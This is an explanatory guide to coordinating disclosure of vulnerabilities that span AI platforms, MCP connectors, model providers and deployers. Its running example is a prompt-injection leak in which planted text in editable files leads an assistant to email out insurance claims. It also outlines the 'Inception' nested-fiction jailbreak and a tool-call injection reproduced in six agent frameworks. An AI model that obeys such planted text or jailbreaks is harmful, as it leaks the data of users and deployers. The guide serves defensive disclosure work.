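Old copies of the documentation still direct reporters to the wrong place. Anthropic used to maintain the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reference servers, which are worked examples for developers, and took reports about them through its programme on the bounty platform HackerOne. It has since donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation. Under MCP's *Security Policy*, as it stood in July 2026, a reporter files a private advisory on GitHub in the repository that contains the flaw, and that repository's maintainers receive it.

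The policy covers the specification and the official software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build MCP clients and servers. Maintainers who receive a report about one SDK check whether the others have the same flaw and contact their maintainers, so that all of them can publish fixes together. If the specification itself is defective, they report it to the specification's maintainers. This is a sensible routine for a horizontal flaw, but it covers only the project's own code. Anyone who finds a flaw in one of the thousands of independent servers has to report it to that server's author.

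The maintainers also exclude some of the project's own code. The copy of Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* that accompanies the reference servers states that the repository is not eligible for vulnerability reports because the servers are educational examples, unfit for production use. That is a fair warning to anyone who might deploy one, but developers also copy examples, and CERT/CC counts insecure sample code among the causes of horizontal flaws. An error in a reference server could reach many products while the example stays unrepaired.

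Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group helps reporters who have filed an advisory and can't find the right maintainer. It also takes disclosure questions that don't fit a single repository. Anyone can join the group and read its Discord channel, so a reporter should ask there for a maintainer's name without describing the flaw.

### Whether a recipient has to pass a report on

The main disclosure guides encourage recipients to forward reports but don't require it. According to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a vendor that cannot fix a reported flaw "may" redirect the reporter to the vendor that can, or "could" itself contact that vendor. FIRST likewise writes that a recipient "can" tell the publisher of an affected open-source library, and reserves "should" for strong recommendations.

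CERT/CC is firmer about flaws that the recipient can fix, saying that the vendor should handle an out-of-scope report of one as though it were in scope. This matters for combination flaws, because several vendors may each be able to break the chain. A platform can't rewrite someone else's email connector, but it can require a person's approval before the connector sends anything. If the reporter asks for that change, the platform has less reason to send them away. It could still answer that an approval prompt is a mitigation, not a fix. CERT/CC's wording allows this reply, but FIRST's broader definition of remediation does not.

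Piao and colleagues recommend that a company building on another firm's model either forward relevant reports to the model provider or tell researchers which models it uses and where to report flaws in them. It is unclear how many companies do so. The study compared policies on 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and response times, but not forwarding.

FIRST's guidelines number the common ways disclosure goes wrong as "variants". In variant 8, a finder tells only one vendor about a flaw that also affects others, perhaps because the finder can't see who else uses the component or because its maker never replied. If nobody forwards the report, the other vendors stay unaware, and customers can't tell whether their own product is safe. A related case is httpoxy, a flaw in software that connects web servers to programs. It was first discovered in 2001 and rediscovered many times by people who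 didn't check other products. A wide investigation began only in 2016, after an exploit appeared in the wild, and led to 14 CVE identifiers.

In Variant 3, a vendor fixes a flaw but does not tell everyone who builds on its product. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed a bug in June 2015 that its developers did not recognise as a vulnerability until May 2016. Companies that had installed the full 2015 release were protected eleven months before those that applied only patches with CVE identifiers. Similarly, if a model provider improved a filter without announcing it, the insurer would not know to check its logs.

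A reporter should therefore contact each necessary party directly, and treat any forwarding as a bonus.

### Whom to tell first

The first report should go to whoever can stop a leak of real data today. In the insurance case, that is the insurer, which can disconnect the email tool within minutes. The reporter should then write to the other parties that could break the chain, preferably all on the same day.

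| Recipient | When | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer | At once, by phone if possible | Disconnect the email tool and check the logs for leaked claims |
| Author of the tool server | Same day | Limit the addresses to which the tool can send email |
| Platform | Same day | Require approval for outgoing email, and find other customers with the same setup |
| Model provider | Same day, if its model contributes to the flaw | Test the planted text and train the model to resist it |
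| File-storage service | Later, if the others need its help | Let customers set narrower access for connectors |
| Other deployers | When they have something useful to do | Separate the email tool from files that outsiders can edit |

If a reporter contacts one vendor at a time, the first could confirm the finding before the reporter takes up anyone else's time, and the flaw is less likely to leak while fewer people know about it. But a vendor approached alone may spend weeks deciding that the problem belongs to someone else, while the others have not started looking. It may also publish a fix that reveals the flaw to anyone studying similar products, a risk that FIRST asks vendors to keep in mind.

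Reporting to everyone on the same day avoids these problems, as long as the reporter keeps the list short. Swapping one component at a time, as described in the previous section, helps narrow the list. If the leak continues with three different models, the reporter can write to the platform and the connector's author first and send the model providers a less urgent note.

A flaw with a single owner, such as the one in PluginLab's login service, needs to be reported to that owner first. Writing first to every plugin developer would have disclosed the flaw to people who couldn't fix the code.

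The order also changes if attackers are already using the flaw. CERT/CC then advises ending the embargo immediately and publishing whatever guidance is available, even if no fix exists.

Some reporters won't have time to contact several parties. CERT/CC notes that many vendors are happy to receive a report from someone who then drops out, and that a coordinator can take over some of the work. Someone who can send only one message should send it to the party that can protect the most people, and say that they have told nobody else.

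### What to put in each report

In Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for its Python SDK, the maintainers request a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, its potential impact and, optionally, a suggested fix. A report that goes to several parties should also include:

- the whole chain of conditions, with the recipient's own condition marked
- the exact products, versions, models and settings, and the number of successes and failures for each combination
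- the change the recipient could make, and the function its users would lose
- the part of the recipient's policy that covers the flaw, or an admission that none does
- everyone else who has received the report, and when
- any real personal or company data the reporter saw, and what they did with it
- the planned publication date and what could change it

Every copy of the report should carry the same reference number. Without a shared number, the model provider could mistake a report forwarded by the platform for a second discovery. An independent discovery suggests that attackers could find the flaw too, which is a reason to publish sooner. CERT/CC advises a vendor that receives a second report of a flaw to check whether someone found it independently or the first report arrived by another route.

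Each party can receive a different version of the report. The model provider and the platform need the exact planted text to reproduce the attack. The insurer only needs to know which tool to disconnect and what to look for in its logs. Sending the text only to those who need it limits the damage if someone carelessly forwards the report.

The covering note can name the other recipients and ask for permission to share replies at the same time:

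> We sent this report on 7 December to the insurer, the platform and the author of the email connector, under the reference CLAIMS-01. We have told no one else. May we tell the other recipients whether you have confirmed the flaw and what you plan to change? We will not forward or quote your replies unless you agree.

It is best to ask this in the first message, because a vendor that has just rejected a report has little reason to let others read its reasoning. The request also separates a vendor's conclusions from its correspondence, since a company may be willing to tell others that it will add an approval prompt but not to circulate an engineer's notes on its systems. FIRST offers some support for the request, as it advises all parties to share their disclosure plans.

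Permission to share each vendor's conclusions is most useful when two vendors blame each other. Suppose the platform replies that the connector should restrict its email addresses, and the connector's author replies that the platform should ask for approval. If both have agreed to share their conclusions, the reporter can show each the other's answer and ask which change will come first. If either refuses, the reporter can still propose a joint call or bring in a coordinator. Some bounty programmes restrict what participants may share, so reporters should read a programme's terms before submitting to it.

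### Reaching thousands of deployers

A reporter can phone one insurer, but thousands of organisations may have connected an email tool to files that outsiders can edit, and no public list of them exists. In 2016 the security researcher Ben Stock and colleagues tested mass notification on more than 44,000 vulnerable websites in *Hey, You Have a Problem*. The main obstacle was reaching the right person, which only about 6% of their messages demonstrably did. When an owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. Roughly three-quarters of all the sites were still exploitable after a month.

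AI platforms are in a better position than those researchers were, because a platform that hosts connectors knows which customers have turned them on and can usually contact their administrators by email or inside the product. The reporter should therefore ask the platform to identify and warn the affected customers. These warnings won't reach organisations that run a copied MCP server on their own machines, and even the server's author may not know who they are. CERT/CC regards publication as part of the notification in such cases, because it helps to identify downstream users whom nobody could name beforehand.

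An early warning can give deployers time to prepare without revealing the flaw. FIRST describes notices that name the product, the worst possible impact and the place where the full advisory will appear. On April 28, 2016, for example, OpenSSL's developers announced that a release with serious security fixes would follow on May 3, which gave companies five days to arrange staff and testing.

This works less well for a combination flaw. Insurers can't act on a notice unless it includes the advice to separate their email tools from shared folders, and that advice reveals most of the problem. But attackers already know that prompt injection exists, so they learn little from general advice to separate the two. The reporter can often give that advice early and hold back only the planted text and the names of the products where it worked.

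Privately warning some customers before others may also be unfair. A vendor may want to tell its largest customers first because they have the most data at risk and a security team it can contact. Smaller customers would then stay exposed for longer and could learn of the flaw only when attackers do. CERT/CC says it aims to give every affected vendor as much information as possible, as soon as possible. A platform that can message all its customers at once has little reason to warn some earlier than others.

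### The study of 118 MCP servers

Independent servers can create the same problem for people reporting flaws, who may have to contact more than a hundred authors. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, October 2026) presents an automated search for flaws in open-source MCP servers. The researchers began with 13,875 records, kept the more popular servers written in Python or JavaScript, and ended with 273 that they could run and that returned at least one successful result.

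Their program used each tool's description to work out what inputs it should accept, then spent a minute sending it inputs that broke those expectations. A language model selected the checks and wrote the first test inputs, but fixed rules determined whether a tool had failed. One tool, for example, was supposed to return screenshots of web pages but also returned images of files on the server's disk. The program flagged 508 possible flaws. The researchers checked them by hand, rejected 103 and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 flaws in 118 servers. If they had reported the raw results, about half of their reports would have been wrong or repeated.

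The flaws vary widely in severity. In 173 cases, a tool returned or logged text without neutralising characters that could mislead another program, which is often a minor problem. Another 64 flaws gave access to files outside the permitted folder, and three let a caller run commands on the host computer.

Ananto and colleagues don't mention notifying the developers of these servers or hearing back from them, though they may have done so without reporting it. The paper lists all the servers tested, gives the types of flaw in several and explains the screenshot flaw in detail. A developer who first learned of a problem from the paper would have had no time to fix it before attackers could read about it too.

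The paper mentions only one report, which concerned a different problem and went to the maintainers of LangGraph. The researchers found that an attacker could write out a tool call and instruct the model to repeat it, and the surrounding software would carry it out. They reproduced this in six agent frameworks, including LangGraph and products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. If the other makers received no report, this closely resembles FIRST's variant 8.

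Telling all 118 authors would have been tedious but possible, taking 59 hours at half an hour per server, not counting replies. A small team could have started with the 79 flaws that exposed files or internal networks, sent data out or let a caller run commands. Each report would have needed the exact input that triggered the flaw, because running the program again might not find it. Three full runs produced about 430 possible flaws each, but only 342 appeared in all three. Some authors would have been unreachable. When the researchers tried to copy the 1,847 repositories on an earlier shortlist, 69 had disappeared or become private.

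The MCP project could not have fixed these servers, which fall outside its policy, but its Security Interest Group could publish clearer guidance on checking inputs.

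## Using a coordinator or a shared reporting system

A reporter who has to reach dozens of connector authors, or who is stuck between two vendors that blame each other, can hand part of the work to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The coordinator also helps the parties agree on a publication date. CERT/CC's *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure* gives several reasons to involve one, including an inexperienced or overstretched reporter, a large number of vendors, and a dispute, all of which could easily apply to the insurer's leak.

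In the United States, reporters now have to choose between two systems. CERT/CC and CISA used to share VINCE, which CERT/CC hosted and CISA sponsored. On September 17, 2026, CISA launched its own replacement, VINCE-NT (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). After November 17, all reports to CISA must go through VINCE-NT, according to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. CERT/CC still takes reports through VINCE.

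CISA has promised stronger support for multi-party cases in VINCE-NT (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). But CERT/CC has already handled a flaw that affected most of the large AI companies, so it is probably the better choice for a leak between commercial products. CISA makes more sense when a flaw threatens government systems or critical infrastructure.

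### From intake to publication

Reporters open a CERT/CC case by submitting a web form with the product and version, a description of the flaw, and the conditions an attacker would need. The chain of conditions described earlier fits well under the last of these. Reporters may use a pseudonym. CERT/CC shares their contact details with vendors unless they object, so anyone who wants to stay anonymous should say so on the form.

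The report is then "pending" while staff decide whether to take it. A reporter with an account can answer any questions from staff inside the system. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes the equivalent check at CISA, where analysts look for existing CVE identifiers and old cases before opening a new one. CERT/CC can turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or staff are short of time (CERT/CC, *An Overview of the Coordination Process*).

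If CERT/CC accepts the case, it works out which vendors are affected and adds them. According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, each vendor then gets an email and can open the case, and a vendor that hears about the case from someone already in it can ask to join. This partly addresses the problem of vendors who never learn of a shared flaw, but it depends on somebody telling them. The reporter can help by listing every product that failed when they swapped components. CERT/CC has warned that a vendor without an account can't read the report, so an unpaid connector author who ignores the invitation may know only that a case exists.

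The coordinators, the reporter and the vendors share one discussion, where they can read each other's posts and download every attached file, so it is hard to give each party a different version of the report. In the insurer's case, the reporter should keep the exact planted text out of the shared files and send it separately to the model provider and the platform. The system's private messages go only to CERT/CC, so the reporter can't use them for this.

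Each vendor then marks itself "Affected", "Unaffected" or "Unknown" for each vulnerability, and can add a statement. The coordinators approve both before publishing them. A vendor can also tick a box to show its answer to the other participants before publication, so the reporter doesn't have to negotiate permission to share the vendor's conclusions. The three labels don't suit combination flaws well. An email connector that works as documented could fairly count as "Unaffected", even though its author could stop the leak by restricting the addresses it accepts. The author's statement is therefore more useful than the label, provided it explains what the author will change.

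The discussion page shows an expected publication date. CERT/CC generally aims for 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, with some room to negotiate. Before that date, the coordinators usually circulate a draft of the public notice, called a vulnerability note, and ask for corrections. They also try to get a CVE identifier for every eligible flaw. When several vendors are involved and it is unclear who should assign the identifier, CERT/CC can assign it. This may help a reporter whose flaw has no obvious product attached.

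CERT/CC cannot make anyone fix a flaw, and it has no procedure for deciding who is at fault. CISA is a government agency, but its binding directives generally don't apply to private companies, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). A coordinator's main leverage is publication. If a vendor does nothing, the coordinator may name it in a public note and record that it didn't respond, though some vendors won't mind this.

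### Two jailbreaks and eight AI services

On April 25, 2025, CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211). The note credits David Kuszmar with one jailbreak, "Inception", which places one fictional scenario inside another. Jacob Liddle reported the other, which starts by asking the model how it should not reply. Almost identical wording worked on competing companies' products. Inception affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service. Liddle's jailbreak affected all of these except Meta AI.

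| Vendor | Date CERT/CC notified it | Days until publication | Published statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Yes, dated March 27 |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X, for Grok | April 8 | 17 | None |
| Microsoft, for Copilot | No entry | – | None |

DeepSeek wrote that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example it received were hallucinations, so no real information had leaked. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving the model's protection. DeepSeek's entry is marked "Not Affected" for Inception and "Unknown" for Liddle's jailbreak, but CERT/CC's own description lists DeepSeek as affected by both.

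These entries conflict, but both sides may have agreed on the facts. DeepSeek disputed that getting past its model's restrictions was the kind of vulnerability the report described, but it didn't deny that someone could do it. CERT/CC published DeepSeek's answer next to its own description and left readers to judge. Coordinators evidently can approve a vendor's statement without agreeing with it.

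CERT/CC also wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks. The note includes a statement only from DeepSeek and lists the other six vendors' status as "Unknown", though some of them may have replied privately. CERT/CC didn't say which services had changed or when, so a company using one of these models couldn't tell whether its provider had acted. CERT/CC's machine-readable copy of the note doesn't contain a CVE identifier either.

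CERT/CC's note still gave the public evidence of a shared weakness under one reference number, which the vendors' own channels probably wouldn't have done. Many of those channels exclude jailbreaks, and no single company had much reason to publish such evidence. CERT/CC rated these two jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but it took the case because the same weakness appeared across so many services, and it notified at least seven companies. The case may also have led to real changes, if CERT/CC's unattributed account of them is right.

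X had only 17 days' notice. It was notified a month after the first group, and the note does not explain why. With a single publication date, whoever is notified last has the least time to respond.

VU#667211 is also only a partial guide to the insurer's leak, because it was a horizontal case. Each AI company could work on its own model without waiting for the others, and nobody had to decide whether the platform, the connector's author or the deployer should act. Coordinators can also handle flaws that arise from a mismatch between components. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), published in November, concerns programs that compare file names differently from Apple's file system. The mismatch lets an attacker overwrite files that the programs were supposed to protect. Several vendors assigned CVE identifiers and issued patches.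 They had ordinary code to correct, whereas the AI companies had to make a model refuse more reliably. One AI company also disputed that it had a vulnerability.

### FLARE-AI: one report for several recipients

CERT/CC's process was built around software vendors. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source form, designed for AI flaws, that can send one report to many organisations. In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee had already proposed coordinated disclosure for AI flaws of all kinds, including those outside security. Organisers tested this approach at that year's DEF CON hacker conference, where disputed reports went to an independent panel, which CERT/CC's procedure does not have. In 2025, Longpre and another group of colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* for a disclosure centre that would pass AI flaw reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI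 provides the delivery part of that plan but has no central staff to manage each case.

To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Four belonged to AI companies, with one each from Anthropic and Google and two from OpenAI. The others came from coordinators such as CERT/CC and CISA, databases of AI incidents, and bodies such as Mozilla and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The systems collect very different amounts of information. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while the one from MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.

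The researchers counted eight of the 12 systems as coordinating across organisations because their operators had a process for sharing reports and a policy on coordinated disclosure. They did not measure how often anyone used the process. They found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

Only the CERT/CC and Google forms have a field for whether the reporter has already published the flaw or plans to. Recipients told the researchers that they need this information to decide what to handle first. It matters even more when several parties are involved, because a connector's author may expect to have three months when the model provider already knows that publication is a week away. When a form has no field for the planned publication date, the reporter should put it at the top of the description.

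The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers and four for coordination bodies. Reporters wanted a short form, and recipients wanted enough detail to act on. Developers said that a model such as Claude reaches users through its own website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products, including Cursor. Developers need to know which route the reporter used, but most forms have a dedicated field only for the model's name. A report can therefore omit the detail that would show whether the platform contributed to the flaw.

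The experts' list has no category for deployers or connector developers, which may partly explain why the system works less well for them.

Suppose someone uses FLARE-AI to report the insurer's leak. They first state whether anyone has already been harmed, whether a malicious person could exploit the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs them to specialised authorities, because even holding the evidence can be a crime. The other answers determine which questions follow. A reporter can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory.

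When the reporter selects the affected model, the software suggests its developer as a recipient. It also suggests CERT/CC for a security flaw and incident databases if harm has occurred. The reporter chooses the recipients, and the software delivers the report by email or directly into their own systems, converting it to the format each one uses. Under the design, developers receive the full technical details, while incident databases receive only public information. Reporters who prefer to send the report themselves can download the file, and the system keeps no copy by default.

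In the insurer's case, this would save the reporter from filling in several forms, but it would probably miss the two parties who could act fastest. The insurer and the small firm that wrote the email connector are both unlikely to be on a list of AI developers and security agencies, so the reporter would still have to trace the supply chain and contact them directly. Longpre and colleagues leave AI supply-chain flaws to future work, including flaws that spread through dependencies on another company's programming interface.

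Delivering a report is only the first part of a coordinator's job. If five organisations receive the same report, each may assume that another will fix the problem. The reporter, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC if it accepts the case, still has to collect their answers and propose a disclosure date.

The evidence that organisations will use FLARE-AI is promising but thin. Longpre and colleagues worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC, MITRE and others, and say several partners have committed to connect to the routing system. The paper's authors include staff from CERT, Google and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, which led to clearer wording and extra options. But the paper has no figures on how many reports the system has delivered or how many flaws developers have fixed because of it. Longpre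 and colleagues leave measuring its effects on reporting and coordination to future work.

### What Gold Eagle accepts

The White House launched Gold Eagle, a cybersecurity clearinghouse, on July 14, 2026, to help government and industry handle the growing number of software flaws that people discover using AI. It shares information between government agencies, critical infrastructure companies and open-source software partners, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). Unlike the AI disclosure centre that researchers proposed, it does not focus particularly on flaws in AI products.

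Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that the White House had named VINCE, the existing disclosure system, as the way for outside reporters to reach Gold Eagle. Staff at CERT/CC's parent institute said that automation and AI would analyse and rank the reports before passing them to CERT/CC. CISA's guidance, quoted by Wiley Rein, was to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure, but that guidance predates VINCE-NT. CISA has now moved its casework, so a reporter who wants Gold Eagle to consider a flaw should probably use VINCE-NT and ask CISA to confirm that the report will reach Gold Eagle.

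Someone could submit a prompt injection flaw in this way, but Gold Eagle may not be able to do much with it. It mainly checks reports, removes duplicates and helps distribute patches, and there is no patch for the insurer's leak. The clearinghouse also cannot force the parties to agree on another remedy. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a means of coordination that cannot order companies to fix flaws.

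It could help more with a coding error that affects hundreds of MCP servers. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked findings before they reached software maintainers and sent fixes to everyone affected. But she warned that CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, doubted that anyone would report flaws to Gold Eagle first, and saw it as a place for flaws that need national coordination. Chainguard, the Linux Foundation, and the partnership of IBM and Red Hat each run their own coordination project, so people who find flaws may soon have to choose between several more hubs.

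### When a coordinator is worth the cost

The most likely drawback is delay. CERT/CC has told users to expect a response within three days, but a response doesn't mean it has accepted the case. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, without more money, reports could wait weeks or even months for an analyst. CERT/CC's usual 45-day disclosure period begins when it first tries to contact a vendor, so any time in the queue is added to those 45 days. If a report waits five weeks, for example, it would be published about 80 days after the reporter submitted it, and the vendors would have known for only the last 45.

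Reporters can avoid most of this by writing directly to the vendors on the day they contact the coordinator. The vendors then have all 80 days to work on the flaw, and the coordinator receives a case that is already under way. The report to the coordinator should include the same reference number and list of recipients as the other reports, and reporters still need to phone the insurer on the first day.

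Coordination also means that more people learn about the flaw, any of whom could leak it, and that the details are stored in another database. Moussouris called a central collection of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries". DIVD CSIRT, the response team of a Dutch disclosure group, lists a 2026 case in which attackers used AI agents to hack the group itself. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by keeping no central store of reports, but recipients still hold copies, and no one has a complete record of who promised what.

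These drawbacks are easiest to accept when the reporter can't handle the disclosure alone. A coordinator can keep the reporter anonymous, and CERT/CC considers both anonymity and the need for mediation when it decides whether to take a case. A coordinator can also help when a large vendor has ignored a lone researcher, or when the platform and the connector's author have each told the reporter to ask the other. A shared discussion at least makes both of them respond where the other can see it.

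A reporter with four responsive vendors can usually manage without a coordinator and bring one in later if the talks stall. Flaws in a single connector rarely need a coordinator unless the connector's author doesn't reply. CERT/CC would probably decline many of the minor cases among the 118 MCP servers with flaws in the *ToFu* study, but it might take the few that let a caller run commands on the host computer.

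## Setting the disclosure clock for several parties

With or without a coordinator, somebody has to pick the day the flaw becomes public. This is fairly easy when only one vendor has to be notified. When several parties are involved, the reporter may still be identifying them weeks after sending the first report, and the publication date can shift by a month or more depending on which party's notification starts the clock.

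### Four ways to count 90 days

Suppose a reporter finds that an assistant leaks files, assumes the platform is at fault and writes to the platform on day 0. Further testing points to a gap in the protocol the assistant uses to call its tools, so the reporter tells the protocol's maintainer on day 20. On day 34 the reporter learns that a deployer is running the same setup on real data and phones it immediately. The table compares four clocks, each with a 90-day period. The last row assumes that the maintainer ships its fix on day 60.

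| Clock | Publication | Platform has | Maintainer has | Deployer has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One date, counted from the first notice | Day 90 | 90 days | 70 days | 56 days |
| One date, counted from the last notice | Day 124 | 124 days | 104 days | 90 days |
| A separate clock for each party | Days 90, 110 and 124 | 90 days | 90 days on paper, 70 in practice | 90 days on paper, 56 in practice |
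| One date, counted from the upstream fix | Day 150 | 150 days | 130 days | 116 days |

A first-notice clock sets one disclosure date for everyone, and nobody can postpone it by sending the reporter to another company. It also gives reporters a reason to notify everyone on the same day. But parties notified late have less time to respond because of delays they didn't cause. The deployer's 56 days are ample for disconnecting a tool, but a maintainer might struggle to change a specification in that time. X had even less time in the jailbreak case, when CERT/CC published 17 days after notifying it.

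A last-notice clock gives latecomers more time, but it leaves everyone who uses the affected products exposed for 34 more days. It also makes it easy for a reluctant vendor to stall. For example, if the platform names another affected company on day 80, publication moves to day 170.

Separate clocks work for separate flaws, such as the three that Salt Labs found around ChatGPT plugins. They fail for a combination flaw because the first publication reveals the rest of it. Publication at the end of the platform's 90 days cuts the last 20 days from the maintainer's period and the last 34 from the deployer's.

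Starting the disclosure period when the upstream fix ships suits a vertical supply chain, where downstream companies can do little until the upstream party has something to give them. The period never starts if the fix never ships, so this approach also needs a final disclosure date. It works poorly for prompt injection, where a model provider may release a series of small improvements, none of which is clearly the fix.

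Restarting the disclosure clock for each new party, as some reporters will be tempted to do, can delay publication by months. If they find *k* parties *g* days apart and give each new one *T* days, publication falls on day (*k* − 1)*g* + *T*. With parties found 30 days apart and 90-day periods, that is day 210 for five parties and day 360 for ten.

A cap prevents this. One workable rule starts from the first notice, guarantees latecomers a minimum and sets an outer limit. With illustrative values of 90, 45 and 120 days, and *L* as the day of the last notice, the rule is:

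publication day = min(max(90, *L* + 45), 120)

In the example *L* is 34, so publication stays on day 90. If the reporter found a party on day 60, publication would move to day 105. With five parties 30 days apart, publication comes on day 120, and the fifth hears about the flaw the same day as the public. That is harsh on the fifth party, although the reporter could soften it by withholding the exact planted text for longer. Only a party whose change is needed to break the chain should be able to move the date. Otherwise, any company that only uses the product could extend the embargo.

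The disclosure clock should start when the reporter sends the report, whether or not anyone acknowledges it. CERT/CC's clock works in much the same way, so a vendor cannot gain time by ignoring a report.

### Default periods in published policies

If CERT/CC's default of 45 days ran from the first notice in the example, the protocol's maintainer would have 25 days and the deployer 11. The policy allows earlier or later publication in unusual cases, such as active exploitation or a flaw that requires a change to an established standard. A gap in the MCP specification might qualify for extra time as a flaw that requires such a change.

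Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor ships a fix within that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days. Under this policy, if the maintainer shipped the fix on day 60, the team would publish on day 90, and the deployer would have 30 days to install the fix.

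In July 2025 Project Zero took up the delay between an upstream fix and its arrival in downstream products. A flaw remains on a user's device until the fix arrives there, however quickly one company passes a patch to another. *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition* kept the existing disclosure periods and added a trial. About a week after reporting a flaw, Project Zero publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the date the 90 days end, but withholds the technical details. Downstream companies can then ask the upstream vendor what is coming and reserve staff to handle it.

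The July 2026 guide by CISA and its partners tells suppliers to state a time frame in their own policies rather than setting a single deadline. The time frame may be a fixed period, a minimum, a maximum or a starting point for negotiation. Suppliers and researchers can then adjust it together, without undue delay. The guide also warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because an attacker may find the flaw independently, and that anyone who knows about a flaw can leak it, even by accident.

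That flexibility is sensible for one supplier and one researcher. It helps less when a platform has a 90-day policy, a connector's author has no policy and a coordinator is working to 45 days, because each can argue that its own time frame is reasonable. The guide's advice to release mitigations within the stated period, even outside the normal product release cycle, is more useful in such a case. For example, a platform could require approval for outgoing email long before the model provider has finished retraining.

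### When policies conflict or a vendor goes quiet

CERT/CC describes three ways to deal with a vendor that publishes faster than the others and won't slow down. Suppose an email connector's developer publishes every security fix within 14 days of a report, while the platform needs 90. The parties can shorten the whole embargo to 14 days. The reporter can instead wait until about day 76 to tell the developer, so that both are ready on day 90. Or the reporter can leave the developer out and let them catch up after publication, which CERT/CC considers nearly always the worst choice.

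The delayed notice suits a horizontal flaw, where each vendor repairs its own product. It suits the insurer's leak less well, because the connector's author can act fastest and could protect every customer by limiting which addresses the tool can email. Waiting 76 days to notify the author would delay that protection. It is better to ask first whether the author could ship the limit as a routine change and explain it only on the shared date. If the author refuses, shortening the embargo is probably safer. A reporter has to know about such a conflict before sending anything, which is another reason to read every recipient's policy first. Legal duties to report to authorities have their own deadlines, whatever the parties agree.

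CERT/CC considers a vendor unresponsive only if it was in contact earlier but has been silent for at least two weeks despite the reporter's repeated attempts to reach it. An agreed embargo date must also have passed or, if nobody set one, six weeks must have gone by since the vendor's last reply.

In the example, suppose the protocol's maintainer replies on day 25 and then goes quiet. With no agreed date, the reporter can treat the maintainer as unresponsive on day 67. If they had agreed to a deadline of day 90, the reporter has to wait until then, which gives the silent vendor 23 more days. That delay seems acceptable because everyone can plan around an agreed date. A vendor that last replied on day 85 would get until day 99, because the two weeks of silence still have to pass.

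Once a vendor fails the test, CERT/CC says the reporter may publish or bring in a coordinator. A reporter who publishes should send the vendor a copy a few days ahead to give it a last chance to prepare. If a vendor instead openly refuses to act, the reporter has no reason to keep waiting.

The test applies to one vendor at a time and doesn't settle what happens to the others. If the maintainer has stopped responding but the platform is testing an approval prompt that it will ship on day 85, publishing on day 67 because the maintainer went silent would expose the platform's users before they have the fix. The reporter should usually keep the shared date and stop letting the silent party influence it.

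### Why more parties call for a shorter embargo

CERT/CC advises reporters and vendors to consider a shorter embargo as they add parties. A simple calculation shows why. If each of *n* parties has a chance *p* of leaking the flaw during the embargo, and the parties leak independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each party's chance of leaking, *p*, is 2%, the chance that at least one leaks is about 6% with three parties, 45% with 30 and 87% with 100. The 2% is illustrative and nobody has measured it. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because parties share chat channels, contractors and journalists' attention. If several would leak for the same reason, the chance that at least one does is lower than the formula gives. But a rumour from one party can also tempt another to speak, which raises every party's *p*.

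The length of the embargo matters as much as the number of parties. If the 2% risk for each party builds up evenly over 90 days, a 45-day embargo cuts it to about 1%, and the total risk for 30 parties falls from 45% to about 26%. The shorter embargo is worthwhile only if the parties can finish in 45 days.

To lower *p* itself, CERT/CC suggests that vendors in a supply chain consider legally binding agreements on disclosure, but it concedes that getting every party to sign is often not feasible. A short embargo is more realistic for a flaw that involves unpaid connector authors and thousands of deployers. CERT/CC also argues for a short embargo when nobody can identify the downstream vendors. An upstream company can use extra time to prepare the customers it knows, but customers it can't name remain exposed and uninformed until the embargo ends.

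### Rediscovery and the PHP embargo

The leak formula includes only people who already know about the flaw, but an outsider can also find it, and AI tools have made that much more likely. The best-documented recent case concerns PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. PHP is not an AI product, but AI tools helped find the flaws, and the embargo involved far more parties than most reporters will deal with.

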